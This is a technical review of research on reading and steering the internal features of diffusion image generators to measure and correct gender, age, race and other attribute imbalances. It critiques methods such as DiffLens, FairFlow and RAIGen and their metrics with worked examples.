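Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, extended the approach to diffusion models, mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4. This model runs the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. Most of their measurements concern the decoder. They used three local descriptors:

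- local scaling, ψ = Σ log σᵢ, which is the logarithm of the volume factor in the density formula;
- local rank, ν = exp(−Σ αᵢ log αᵢ), where αᵢ is each singular value's share of their sum;
- local complexity, the number of linear regions that meet a small neighbourhood of the decoder's input.

The σᵢ are the singular values of the Jacobian. Local rank is an effective number of dimensions. It is 2 for two equal singular values and about 1.06 when their shares are 99% and 1%. Local complexity is high where the decoder's behaviour changes abruptly.

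The descriptors mostly follow the visual content of an image. Among 20,000 ImageNet photographs, those with low scaling showed the main subject against a simple background, and those with high scaling were busier. Photographs with high rank had finer textures. When Humayun, Amara and colleagues distorted 10,000 photographs, blurring lowered the scaling and adding noise raised it. When they grouped 50,000 images by scaling, the variety within a group increased from low to medium scaling, then fell in the highest groups. A set of 100 prompts known to reproduce training images gave lower scaling than 100 ordinary captions.

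The density of images depends on both the decoder's scaling and the distribution of its inputs, and the decoder's Jacobian contains no information about that distribution. The inputs come from the diffusion process, which makes some far more likely than others, depending on the prompt. Humayun, Amara and colleagues treat scaling as a measure of how unlikely an image is. That would hold if the inputs were uniformly distributed, because the density would then be proportional to e^(−ψ), and low scaling would mean a crowded region.

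Their own results show the problem with reading scaling as density. Blurring a photograph lowers its scaling, but this doesn't mean that Stable Diffusion often produces blurred photographs. They also examined a plane through the decoder's inputs for a cat, a dog and a fox. The decoder produced broken images far from these three points, yet the scaling was lower there than between them. If lower scaling meant denser samples, the broken images would be more common than recognisable animals.

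Scaling can also be used to control what a model generates. Humayun, Amara and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the range in which an image's scaling falls, then used its predictions to steer generation. Steering towards higher scaling added texture and background detail and made sets of images more varied, while lower scaling blurred the images and removed detail. These results link scaling to visual complexity, but the researchers didn't measure whether steering changed the proportions of any demographic group.

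The later *Geometric Decoupling* (Liang, Chen and Lai, 2026) examined Stable Diffusion 3.5 and another text-to-image model, FLUX.1. It kept local scaling but redefined local complexity as how quickly the direction that changes the image most rotates from one latent point to the next. For each image, it also measured how much fine detail the change along that direction contained. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, scaling had a rank correlation of 0.84 with this detail for ordinary prompts and 0.82 for strange ones, such as a melting chair. For complexity, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.08.

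The correlation for scaling is high partly because the two measures share a term. The size of the image change is the Jacobian's largest singular value, which is also used to compute the scaling, so a larger Jacobian raises both measures even if the kind of detail stays the same.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether these measures could distinguish images made from strange prompts from those made from ordinary prompts, using 500 of each. Complexity divided by the amount of detail had an AUC of 0.816, while scaling alone had an AUC of 0.199. They count the scaling result as a failure, but reversing the direction they had assumed gives an AUC of 0.801, so scaling separated the groups almost as well. Because they chose equal numbers of strange and ordinary prompts, the test can't measure how often the model produces strange images in normal use.

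## Gender, age and race features in face-generating diffusion models

Density measures aren't tied to any particular property, so researchers need labels to find out which faces a change in sampling affects. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the labels instead. They choose an attribute such as gender, look for the features that represent it inside a diffusion model, and turn those features up or down to balance the outputs. They tested their method, DiffLens, on Stable Diffusion and on P2, a model that generates faces without a prompt. P2 was trained on the celebrity photographs in CelebA-HQ and generates about three men for every seven women.

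### How DiffLens selects features

DiffLens works on the U-Net's bottleneck. The researchers

1. generated images (35,000 with P2 and 100,000 with Stable Diffusion) and trained a top-k sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck activations, with k = 32 and a dictionary of 4,096 features for P2 and 5,120 for Stable Diffusion;
2. trained a small linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations, using 1,000 images per class;
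3. scored every feature by its influence on this classifier over 1,000 generated images per attribute, and kept the 30 features with the highest scores;
4. multiplied those features by a constant during generation, or added a constant to them.

The scores in step 3 come from a technique called integrated gradients. Let s be the list of feature values for an image, s′ a baseline, and F(s) the probability that the classifier assigns to a class, such as "male". The score of feature i is

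Sᵢ = (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + a(s − s′)) / ∂sᵢ da

The calculation moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. At each point along this line, the derivative measures how a slight increase in feature i affects the predicted probability. Feature i's score is the average of these derivatives multiplied by the total change in feature i. For P2, the baseline sets every feature to zero. The researchers then add up each feature's scores over all images and denoising steps.

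The scores of all features for one image add up to F(s) − F(s′), so they divide the total change in the prediction among the features. Suppose there are only two features, with values s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 5, and

F = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2s₁ + 0.04s₂)))

F rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.9. Feature 1 contributes 2 of the 2.2 units in the exponent, so its score is 0.36. Feature 2 contributes the other 0.2, so its score is only 0.04 even though it is five times as active as feature 1.

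F is the output of the classifier from step 2, so a high score shows that a feature affects the classifier's prediction. Only step 4 shows whether the feature also affects the finished image. In that step, DiffLens adds only the change in the selected features to the original activations, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't alter the image.

### Fairness Discrepancy

Shi and colleagues measure imbalance with the Fairness Discrepancy (FD), the distance between the reference distribution q and the distribution p in the generated images:

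FD = √( Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² )

The sum runs over the classes of the attribute, and q is usually an even split. For a generator that draws 30% men and 70% women,

FD = √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.283

A generator with 70% men and 30% women has the same FD as one with 30% men and 70% women, so the score doesn't show which group the model over-generates. Measured against an even split, the highest possible FD is 0.707 for two classes, 0.816 for three and 0.866 for four, so scores for gender, age and race are hard to compare.

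Each pᵢ is the average probability that an image classifier assigns to class i. If the classifier gives each of 100 faces a 60% probability of being a woman's, p is 0.6 and the FD is 0.141. Counting each face's most likely label instead would give 100 women and an FD of 0.707. This averaging may partly explain why P2's measured FD of 0.226 corresponds to a 34:66 split, although its gender ratio is about 3:7.

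An FD of zero means only that the outputs match the target distribution q, which could be an even split or real-world rates. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) call matching an even split "demographic parity" and matching real-world rates "proportional representation". They also found that studies commonly measure the distance to a target without stating how small it must be for a model to pass. FD doesn't set a passing threshold either.

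### Results on P2 and Stable Diffusion

Shi and colleagues generated 10,000 images per attribute with P2. With Stable Diffusion, they generated 500 images for each of four occupations and averaged the results. Stable Diffusion mostly generates men for two of these occupations (doctor and firefighter) and women for the other two (nurse and receptionist). The researchers sorted faces into two genders, three age groups and four racial groups.

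They compared DiffLens with several other methods. Latent editing adds a learned vector to the whole bottleneck, and latent direction learns such a vector for each concept in a text-to-image model. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) introduced distribution guidance, which steers a whole batch of images towards chosen proportions. The table gives the FD for each method.

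| Method | P2: gender | P2: age | P2: race | Stable Diffusion: gender | Stable Diffusion: age | Stable Diffusion: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.592 | 0.718 | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| DiffLens | 0.002 | 0.401 | 0.447 | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Latent editing | 0.003 | 0.606 | 0.317 | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.048 | 0.511 | 0.494 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
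| Latent direction | – | – | – | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning | – | – | – | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |

DiffLens gave P2 an almost exactly even gender split but left large imbalances in age and race. Assuming the smaller groups were equally common, the largest age group's share fell from about 82% to 66%, and the largest racial group's from about 87% to 64%.

The very small gender scores are reported more precisely than the measurement allows. Even a perfectly balanced generator would have an FD of about 0.006 in a typical sample of 10,000 images, so 0.002 and 0.003 are equally good results. Label errors have a larger effect. With the error rates of the better classifier that Teo and colleagues tested on StyleGAN2 faces, a reported share of exactly 50% women would mean a true share of about 51.9% and a true FD of 0.027.

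On race, latent editing did better than DiffLens on P2, and latent direction and fine-tuning both did much better than DiffLens on Stable Diffusion. Shi and colleagues point out that DiffLens kept the images more similar to the originals than latent direction did. However, a method that moves more faces from one group to another will change the images more. Shi and colleagues suggest that their race results are weaker because racial categories are hard to define and evaluate, and because the training data may be imbalanced.

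The published settings may explain the age result on P2. For each batch, DiffLens picks one of three age groups at random and multiplies that group's features by a set factor. The factor is 3 for old people and 1 for the other two groups, which leaves their features unchanged. About a third of the batches would therefore become older, and the procedure would add no young faces. The result of 0.049 on Stable Diffusion must come from other settings, because nearly everyone in its original images belonged to one age group, presumably adults.

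Plitsis and colleagues tested DiffLens on a wider list of occupations and found that it overcorrected. Stable Diffusion generated 53% men without DiffLens and 31% with it. The share of Black people rose from 10% to 40%, well above the 25% of an even split among four groups. With prompts from their automated search, the share of men rose to 67%. A setting that balances the output for one set of prompts can therefore create a new excess for another.

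### Active features and influential features

To find out which part of DiffLens was responsible for the improvement, Shi and colleagues selected both original units and autoencoder features on P2 in two ways, by how active they were and by their attribution scores. FID measures how far the images are from real ones, and similarity compares each image with its original version.

| What they changed | FD for gender | FID | Similarity |
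|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 | 33.38 | – |
| Most active units | 0.190 | 34.27 | 0.806 |
| Most active autoencoder features | 0.303 | 32.70 | 0.939 |
| Units with the highest attribution scores | 0.072 | 41.68 | 0.860 |
| Features with the highest attribution scores (DiffLens) | 0.002 | 31.93 | 0.948 |

Changing the most active units barely reduced the imbalance, and changing the most active autoencoder features made it worse. Selecting what to change by attribution reduced the imbalance a great deal, even without an autoencoder, but changing the original units damaged the images. The autoencoder mainly helped preserve the rest of the image.

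High activity is a poor guide to influence because the most active features may represent something that all faces share. In the two-feature example, feature 2 ranks first by activity but last by influence. A researcher who looks for an over-generated property by listing the strongest activations could be misled in the same way.

The selected features also show what the classifier uses to recognise an attribute. Shi and colleagues examined some of the gender features by hand and found that they represented short hair, moustaches and turning the head to the side. Head turning was also among the age features, because many of the older men appeared in side view. Scaling up such features may change the measured gender ratio partly through stereotypes of how men and women look. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels cannot be checked against a person's actual identity, because generated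 people have none.

### Predicting a batch's attribute distribution

Attribution scores give some information about how often a property appears. For each image, the scores add up to F(s) − F(s′). Averaging this total over many ordinary outputs and adding F(s′) gives the average predicted probability of the class, an estimate of its share. DiffLens uses the scores only to rank features. Parihar and colleagues had already estimated the share more directly.

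Their Attribute Distribution Predictor is a linear classifier on the bottleneck activations, with separate weights for each denoising step. The model generates N images side by side, and the predictor averages its class probabilities over the batch:

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ softmax(Wₜhᵢ + bₜ)

Here hᵢ is the activation vector of image i, Wₜ and bₜ are the weights and offsets for step t, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. If the predictor gives four half-finished faces probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 of being women, p̂ for women is the average, 0.7.

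The sampler then changes the activations slightly to bring p̂ closer to the chosen reference q, and continues:

h ← h − γ · (gradient of the distance between p̂ and q)

The constant γ sets the strength of the change. The method controls the proportions of the batch without fixing in advance which images should show men, so it mostly changes faces that were already ambiguous. Parihar and colleagues had found that they could change such faces from women to men without much damage, but that clearly female faces came out distorted. Assigning each image a gender in advance gave P2 an FD of 0.113, compared with 0.049 for distribution guidance.

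The estimate p̂ is the closest that any of these methods comes to reading an imbalance from inside the model. It covers all the images in a batch, including those without the property, and it can show an excess before the images are finished. The linear predictor was right for 92.1% of images on average across the denoising steps. If it made errors equally often for men and women, a batch with 30% men would appear to have

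0.3 × 0.921 + 0.7 × 0.079 ≈ 33%

which is close enough to reveal the imbalance. Accuracy on ordinary outputs may be lower, because the training images for gender were the clearest examples, the 1,000 photographs that best matched the description "a male" and the 1,000 that matched it least. Predictions are also poor in the earliest steps, when the image is still mostly noise.

Batch size also affects FD. The share of women varies by chance by about 5 percentage points in batches of 100 and about 35 in batches of two. Guiding every pair towards one man and one woman is nearly as restrictive as assigning genders in advance. It left an FD of 0.108, compared with 0.046 for batches of 100.

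Reading the activations still requires labelled data. Parihar and colleagues trained the predictor on 2,000 photographs whose labels came mostly from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When they used a predictor trained on celebrity photographs to guide Stable Diffusion, it had little effect, so they trained a new one on Stable Diffusion's own images. The predictor is essentially an attribute classifier that uses activations instead of pixels, so labelling takes less computation and can happen earlier in the generation process.

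In the eyeglasses experiment, the reference was an even split between faces with and without glasses. Distribution guidance lowered the FD from 0.251 to 0.014, so about half of the generated faces wore glasses. People with glasses are a minority in the training photographs, so the "fair" model over-generates glasses relative to the training data.

Results also depend on how they are measured. Parihar and colleagues reported an initial gender FD of 0.178 for P2, which corresponds to a 37:63 split, while Shi and colleagues got 0.226 for the same model with a different classifier. When Parihar and colleagues tested MaGNET, it reduced the larger gender's share of StyleGAN2 faces from about 72% to 69%, a smaller drop than its developers had reported.

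### Diffusion transformers

Many newer image generators have no bottleneck, or narrow middle layer, from which to read activations. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, for example, use diffusion transformers, which process the image as a sequence of tokens through a stack of similar layers. Text and image tokens influence each other in the same attention calculation, so these models don't have the separate cross-attention layers that a U-Net uses to bring in the prompt.

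Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, therefore looked for layers that matter most for demographic attributes. They wrote pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but different attributes, such as a male and a female doctor, and ran both from the same starting noise. In the first run they replaced the image-token output of one layer with that from the second run, for the early part of the process only. The layer's score is

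C = 1 − (perceptual distance between the altered image and the second image)

A high score means that replacing this layer's output alone made the first image look like the second. In FLUX.1-dev, the scores peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3, the highest-scoring layers were 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. Chen and colleagues call these layers "semantic binding hubs". They conclude from the attention patterns that the early hubs lay out the image, the middle ones transfer attributes from the text to the image, and the late ones spread this information across the image. Layer 26 of FLUX.1-dev had little attention activity, and their explanation of its role is only tentative.

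The score has two weaknesses as evidence about gender or race. Perceptual distance measures changes across the whole image, so a layer that changes the pose or background can also score highly. The prompts also state the attribute, so the test shows where an explicit word like "female" takes effect, which may not be where the model determines a doctor's gender when the prompt doesn't specify it.

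Their method, FairFlow, learns a steering vector for each attribute and hub and adds it to the image tokens in the early steps. They measure balance with a score that runs in the opposite direction from FD:

fairness = 1 − Σ|pᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

where k is the number of groups. A single group scores 0, an even split scores 1 and a 3:7 gender split scores 0.6.

| Model | Attribute | Unmodified | FairFlow |
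|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Gender | 0.084 | 0.600 |
| | Race | 0.164 | 0.489 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Gender | 0.113 | 0.597 |
| | Race | 0.176 | 0.656 |

These scores may understate the balance FairFlow achieved. Chen and colleagues generated six images per occupation prompt. If they calculated the score for each occupation separately, a generator equally likely to produce a man or a woman in each image would score only 0.69 on average, because six images usually wouldn't include exactly three of each.

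Steering randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3 brought the gender score to 0.430, which is about two-thirds of the improvement FairFlow achieved by steering the hubs. The proportion was similar for race. The hubs are better places to intervene, but the results don't show that the imbalance arises there.

Chen and colleagues also followed the text tokens of neutral prompts through Stable Diffusion 3. Early in generation, these tokens became more similar to those of the stereotyped prompt than to those of the opposite one. They interpret this as a feedback loop in which the emerging image influences the text tokens, which then reinforce the image. The shift is a sign of the model's default even though the tested prompt doesn't name the attribute, but measuring it requires a stereotyped prompt and its opposite for comparison. The same shift would be expected in any single run heading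 towards a stereotyped image, so measuring how much the model over-generates the stereotype still requires counting the runs that head towards it.

### Rebalancing and the cause of the imbalance

Shi and colleagues describe the features they found as the mechanism behind biased outputs. Their interventions show that changing these features changes the gender, age or race of the people in the images, but not that the same features made the original outputs unbalanced.

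One reason is that many of these methods produce balance by design. For age and race, DiffLens chooses the target group at random with equal probabilities. *EquiSteer* (2026) does the same when it steers the cross-attention layers. Suppose a method pushes half of the images towards men and half towards women, and succeeds in a share c of cases, leaving the others as they were. If men originally made up a share p, the new share is

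c/2 + (1 − c) · p

With c = 0.9, the share of men falls from 90% to 54% in one generator and rises from 10% to 46% in another. Strong enough control over gender will balance both generators, whatever caused the imbalance.

Researchers have also reduced imbalances by intervening in different parts of the model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, intervened in the text encoder, before the image network runs. Reducing an imbalance by intervening in one part therefore doesn't rule out a cause in another.

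Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied the model's defaults more directly. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled the images, and trained linear classifiers to predict the labels from each layer's activations. The predictions were better after self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information, than after the cross-attention layers that bring in the prompt. Steering after self-attention also reduced the gender FD to 0.085, compared with 0.365 after cross-attention in the same blocks. The researchers suggest that when the prompt is neutral, the starting noise determines the unspecified attributes, and self-attention combines scattered cues, such as a hairstyle and lipstick, into one consistent person.

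They also tested whether activations differ between men the model draws by default and men it draws on request. A linear classifier distinguished the two with 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 71% for women and 89% for younger people. This matters for DiffLens on Stable Diffusion because its classifier learned from prompts that stated gender, age and race, so it may have learned patterns that partly differ from those behind the defaults.

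Steering, however, worked about equally well with directions learned from neutral prompts (gender FD of 0.089) and from explicit prompts (0.087). A direction can therefore balance the outputs equally well whether or not it comes from the model's default choices, so successful balancing is weak evidence about what caused the imbalance. Zaleska and colleagues got a lower FD than DiffLens for race (0.266 against 0.401) but higher FDs for gender and age.

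A stronger test would be to train the same generator on sets of photographs with different gender ratios and check whether the activity of the selected features changes along with the outputs. This would show whether the features follow the imbalance, but only for attributes the researchers had named beforehand. That limit applies because the search for hub layers begins with prompts that name an attribute, and every other method here begins with a labelled one.

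## Finding attributes a text-to-image model encodes but rarely shows

RAIGen, by Sreelatha and colleagues, doesn't need anyone to name an attribute first, unlike the methods for rebalancing faces. It searches a text-to-image model's features for attributes that appear in few of the images for a given prompt, such as women among pictures of doctors. These attributes are under-produced, so reversing the search might find over-produced ones.

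RAIGen measures rarity in the model's own outputs, not in the training data or the real world, so a rare attribute isn't necessarily under-generated. For the prompt "a photo of an assistant", RAIGen found cats and dogs in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. Animals appeared in 15% of the images, and Sreelatha and colleagues describe them as a suppressed mode. But probably far fewer than 15% of real photographs of assistants show an animal. If so, SDXL over-generates animals for this prompt.

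### Matryoshka autoencoders

Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to break up broad concepts as their dictionaries grow. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes a feature in a small language model that was active on female words, including "she" and the names Lily and Sue. In a larger dictionary, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" because a separate feature for that name fired instead. Training favours this arrangement, known as absorption, because one "Lily" feature whose direction includes "female" can replace two active features. As with split features, the general feature's firing frequency then understates how often the property occurs.

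A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, reduces absorption by training dictionaries of several sizes inside one another. With two sizes, the loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖²

where x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first part of the dictionary alone and x̂₂ the reconstruction from all of it. The first part has to work without the specialised features, which pushes it towards broad concepts. Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, using features for the first letter of a word. The absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary autoencoder that was equally sparse. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and training took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't remove such faults completely.

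RAIGen trains a new autoencoder for each prompt, on bottleneck activations from 5,000 images. The dictionary has 20,480 features, but RAIGen searches only the first 2,048, the coarsest level, because finer features often represent fragments of a concept. When Sreelatha and colleagues tried an ordinary autoencoder on pictures of doctors, one feature responded mainly to the right eye and another to the left, and both were wrongly ranked as rare attributes. The size of the coarse level is a compromise, because with 1,280 features the search missed some demographic attributes, including Black skin, and with 10,240 the attributes it found were less rare.

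A drawback of this choice is that some rare attributes may be represented only in the part of the dictionary that RAIGen does not use. Training pushes the coarse features towards what is common, and Bussmann and colleagues found that early features fire more often than later ones.

### The minority score

RAIGen ranks features by combining their firing frequency ν with their distinctiveness d. To compute d, it uses CLIP to turn every image into a vector that reflects its content. It averages these vectors, weighting each image by how strongly it activates the feature, and measures the cosine distance between this average and the plain average of all the images. After rescaling ν and d to run from 0 to 1 across the features, it computes

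minority score = d × (1 − ν)

Three invented features show how the score works, taking the values as already rescaled.

| Feature | ν | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and distinct | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.784 |
| Common | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| Rare but meaningless | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Ranking by low frequency alone would put the meaningless feature first. Such a feature might fire on a few unrelated images, whose average is close to the overall average, so its distinctiveness is low. Ranking by distinctiveness alone can't separate a rare attribute from an equally distinctive common one. If the first feature were active in 60% of images, its d could still be 0.80, but its score would fall to 0.32.

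The frequency term has little effect among features that are all fairly rare. A feature with ν = 0.20 and d = 0.98 scores the same 0.784 as the first one, although it is active in ten times as many images. The frequency is also a rough measure, because a feature counts as active in an image if it fires at any of the bottleneck's 64 positions. A feature that fired at random on 1% of positions would be active in about 47% of images.

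Sreelatha and colleagues compared three rankings of features for SDXL's pictures of doctors. They asked GPT-5.2 to name what each top feature represented, then used vision-language models to check how many images showed the named attributes.

| Ranking | Features GPT-5.2 could name | Average share of images with the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 37.5% | 8.0% |
| High distinctiveness | 90% | 25.7% |
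| Minority score | 80% | 15.0% |

The combined score gave mostly nameable features with fairly rare attributes. The comparison covers only about ten features per ranking, so the difference between 80% and 90% is a single feature.

### A test with planted rare features

To check whether low firing frequency indicates rarity, Sreelatha and colleagues used a kind of artificial data designed by Bussmann and colleagues. The true features form a tree, and each can be present only if its parent is, so some are much rarer than others. Sreelatha and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on these data, paired each learned feature with the true one it matched best, and repeated the experiment 20 times. The rank correlation between the learned features' firing frequencies and the true frequencies averaged 0.991. The least active learned features also matched the rarest true ones much more often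 than randomly chosen features did.

The experiment shows that firing frequencies can rank both common and rare properties almost perfectly when each feature stands for one property. But the dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were true features, and nobody knows the right number for an image model. In SDXL, most of the least active features had no recognisable meaning.

### Rare attributes in Stable Diffusion and FLUX

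The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, with ten occupations from WinoBias (a test set for gender bias) and 50 captions from COCO (a collection of everyday photographs). RAIGen kept the top-scoring 10% of features and removed near-duplicates. GPT-5.2 then named each feature based on the images that activated it most and heatmaps of where it was active.

Some of the attributes were demographic, such as female doctors and writers with afro-textured hair. Sreelatha and colleagues also show attributes that would be hard to guess in advance, such as a doctor in a framed portrait, a sheriff on horseback and luggage with a cartoon face.

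The researchers used two vision-language models to check every image for each attribute and verify that the attributes were rare. The attributes appeared in an average of 20.5% of the occupation images and 22.0% of the caption images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in 19.4% and 19.9% of those from SDXL. In a separate study, 25 people each looked at ten random images per occupation from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how many showed each of six attributes. The average count ranged from 0.7 of the ten images for chief executives to 2.6 for sheriffs.

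The activations supply candidate attributes, and these counts establish that they are rare. A simpler way of finding candidates worked less well. Sreelatha and colleagues sorted SDXL's images into 50 clusters by their CLIP vectors and had GPT-5.2 name the ten smallest. Across six occupations, the named attributes appeared in 30–69% of images, compared with 13–25% for RAIGen. The ten smallest clusters each contain on average at most 2% of the images, so the names must have described things that were also common in other clusters. A rare group of images therefore doesn't guarantee a rare attribute.

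The results changed little when the researchers replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, which gave nine of the same top ten features for doctors. The number of images mattered more. With 1,000 images instead of 5,000, GPT-5.2 could name only half of the top features, and the named attributes appeared in 41% of images rather than 15%.

FLUX.1-schnell is a diffusion transformer with no bottleneck, so the researchers read a middle layer instead. The attributes they found for doctors appeared in 11% of images, but more of the high-scoring features were hard to interpret than in the U-Net models. They suspect the layer's activations correspond less closely to regions of the image.

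They also pooled the attributes found for doctors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL, and counted all of them in 1,000 images from each version. Version 1.4 generated few women and few Black doctors, and version 2.1 partly corrected this. SDXL overemphasised beards and put most doctors in a clinical office, while the earlier versions showed more varied backgrounds, such as bookshelves and hospital corridors. An attribute that is rare in one model may be too common in another, so it can be worth counting there too.

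### Amplifying the rare attributes

To make the attributes more common, Sreelatha and colleagues had a language model add them to the prompt. They generated about half the images from the original prompt and the rest from the revised one. A discrepancy score, which is zero for an even split, fell from 0.50 to 0.22 for occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.49 to 0.23 in SDXL. The images matched the original prompts slightly less well.

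If the score is the two-class Fairness Discrepancy, as its description suggests, the first result means that an attribute's share rose from about 15% to 34%. The revised prompts alone would then have produced it in about 54% of images, because (15 + 54)/2 ≈ 34. Naming a rare attribute in the prompt evidently makes it appear much more often, but many images still lack it. The experiment changed only the prompts, not the features, so it doesn't show that the features RAIGen selects cause the attributes.

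### Why low scores don't reveal dominant attributes

A low minority score doesn't reliably indicate a dominant attribute. In the invented example, the feature with the lowest score is the meaningless one, not the common one. The problem follows from how RAIGen measures distinctiveness. Suppose a feature is either off or on at a fixed strength, and let a and b be the average CLIP vectors of the images with the feature on and off. The overall average is νa + (1 − ν)b, so

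a − overall average = (1 − ν)(a − b)

For a feature that is on in 95% of images, a differs from the overall average by only 5% of the difference between a and b. A dominant attribute therefore gets a low score because it largely determines the average. A meaningless feature also gets a low score, because a and b are nearly the same, so the score can't be used to distinguish the two.

Sreelatha and colleagues examined the lowest-scoring features for doctors and found no coherent dominant attributes. The heatmaps were diffuse or highlighted small patches. They propose that common attributes vary in many related ways, so the autoencoder spreads them over many features, while a rare attribute is compact enough to fit in one. They didn't test this explanation, and the evidence comes from inspecting features for a single prompt.

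If they are right, looking for high firing frequencies won't solve the problem either. Suppose 90% of the doctors in a model's images wear a white coat, and six features each fire on a different 15% of the images, depending on the coat's shape or position. Each feature would look fairly rare even though most of the images show a white coat. A feature that fires on 90% of the images may just represent the presence of a person, which is expected in pictures of doctors.

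RAIGen gives indirect evidence of dominance when an attribute has only two values. If few doctors in the generated images are women, most must be men. With more than two values, the rarity of one doesn't show which of the others is common.

### What replaces a suppressed attribute

Reducing a dominant attribute doesn't raise all the others equally. Sreelatha and colleagues used SDXL to generate 500 images each of doctors and managers. 95.6% of the doctors and 87.0% of the managers were White. They then generated 500 more of each with a negative prompt listing terms such as "caucasian" and "european". In guidance, a negative prompt replaces the empty prompt, so the sampler moves away from what it describes. The share of White people fell substantially, but an increase in Black people made up most of the difference, and the share of East Asian people rose only modestly.

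Some unevenness is to be expected even if the suppression treats all other groups alike. If the dominant share falls from w to w′ and the other groups keep their relative sizes, each of their shares grows by a factor of

(1 − w′) / (1 − w)

Suppose three groups have shares of 90%, 8% and 2%, and suppression lowers the first to 40%. If the other two keep their relative proportions, each grows by a factor of 0.60/0.10 = 6, to 48% and 12%. Compared with an even split, the second group goes from far too rare to too common, while the third is still too rare. The experiment covers only one negative prompt and two occupations, so we can't tell from it how much the prompt's wording added to this effect.

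Correcting one attribute can also unbalance another. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) rebalanced eight attributes of people in Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, for 26 occupations. In more than 29% of cases, another attribute became less balanced. In another example, the model generated South Asian athletes mostly as men, so increasing the athletes' ethnic diversity reduced their gender diversity. A lower rate for the suppressed attribute is therefore not enough to show that the outputs are balanced.

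### Finding dominant attributes from the outputs

D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *OpenBias*, look for dominant attributes without using activations. A language model reads captions and proposes attributes that might be unbalanced, with their possible values. The image model generates pictures from the captions, and a visual question-answering model determines which value each picture shows. The severity of an imbalance over n values with shares pᵢ is

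severity = 1 + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

which is 0 for an even split and 1 if a single value takes everything. A 90:10 split scores 0.53. The method can find imbalances with no connection to demographics, such as a preference for yellow trains or Apple laptops. Its choice of the dominant value agreed with people's in 67% of cases.

In the comparison by Sreelatha and colleagues, the attributes OpenBias found appeared in 94.1% of occupation images and 93.3% of caption images. They report the same figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, so they may have measured them only once. OpenBias finds common attributes and compares their distribution only with an even split.

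OpenBias also depends on which biases its language model proposes. Cohen and colleagues ran it on 200 prompts that their own search had flagged as biased, and it proposed only 19 kinds of bias. For a hedgehog in a rattan basket, its candidates were the type of animal and the basket's material, and it discarded both because the caption already specified them. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports 31.1% accuracy for OpenBias and 91.6% for its own method, on a benchmark that includes details OpenBias wasn't designed for, such as spiky hair.

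Sparse autoencoder features can reveal excesses if they come with a reference. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used DINOv2, a separate image-recognition network, to process real photographs and images generated from their captions. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2's activations and compared each feature's average activation in the two sets:

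δ = σ(average in generated images − average in real images)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps a difference of zero to 0.5. A feature counts as exaggerated if δ is above 0.9 and suppressed if δ is below 0.1. Across four image generators, wooden backgrounds and palm trees were among the exaggerated concepts, and bird feeders and DVDs among the suppressed ones.

This comparison finds both over-generated and under-generated features, but it uses another network's activations, so it doesn't show where in the generator an excess arises. It also combines how often a feature is active with how strongly it is active. If a feature always activates with strength 5, and does so in 0.1% of real images and 1% of generated ones, the averages are 0.005 and 0.05. That gives δ ≈ 0.51, so the test would miss a tenfold over-generation. Conversely, a feature that is active equally often in both sets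 can count as exaggerated if it activates much more strongly in the generated images.

### Attributes that RAIGen cannot find

RAIGen can't find an attribute that the text-to-image model doesn't encode. Sreelatha and colleagues mention non-binary people and some cultural groups as possible examples. For comparison, they adapted OpenBias to use its language model to generate a list of rare attributes, such as Hispanic teachers. On average, the listed attributes appeared in 2.1% of occupation images and 5.8% of caption images. They conclude that the text-to-image model doesn't encode these attributes at all.

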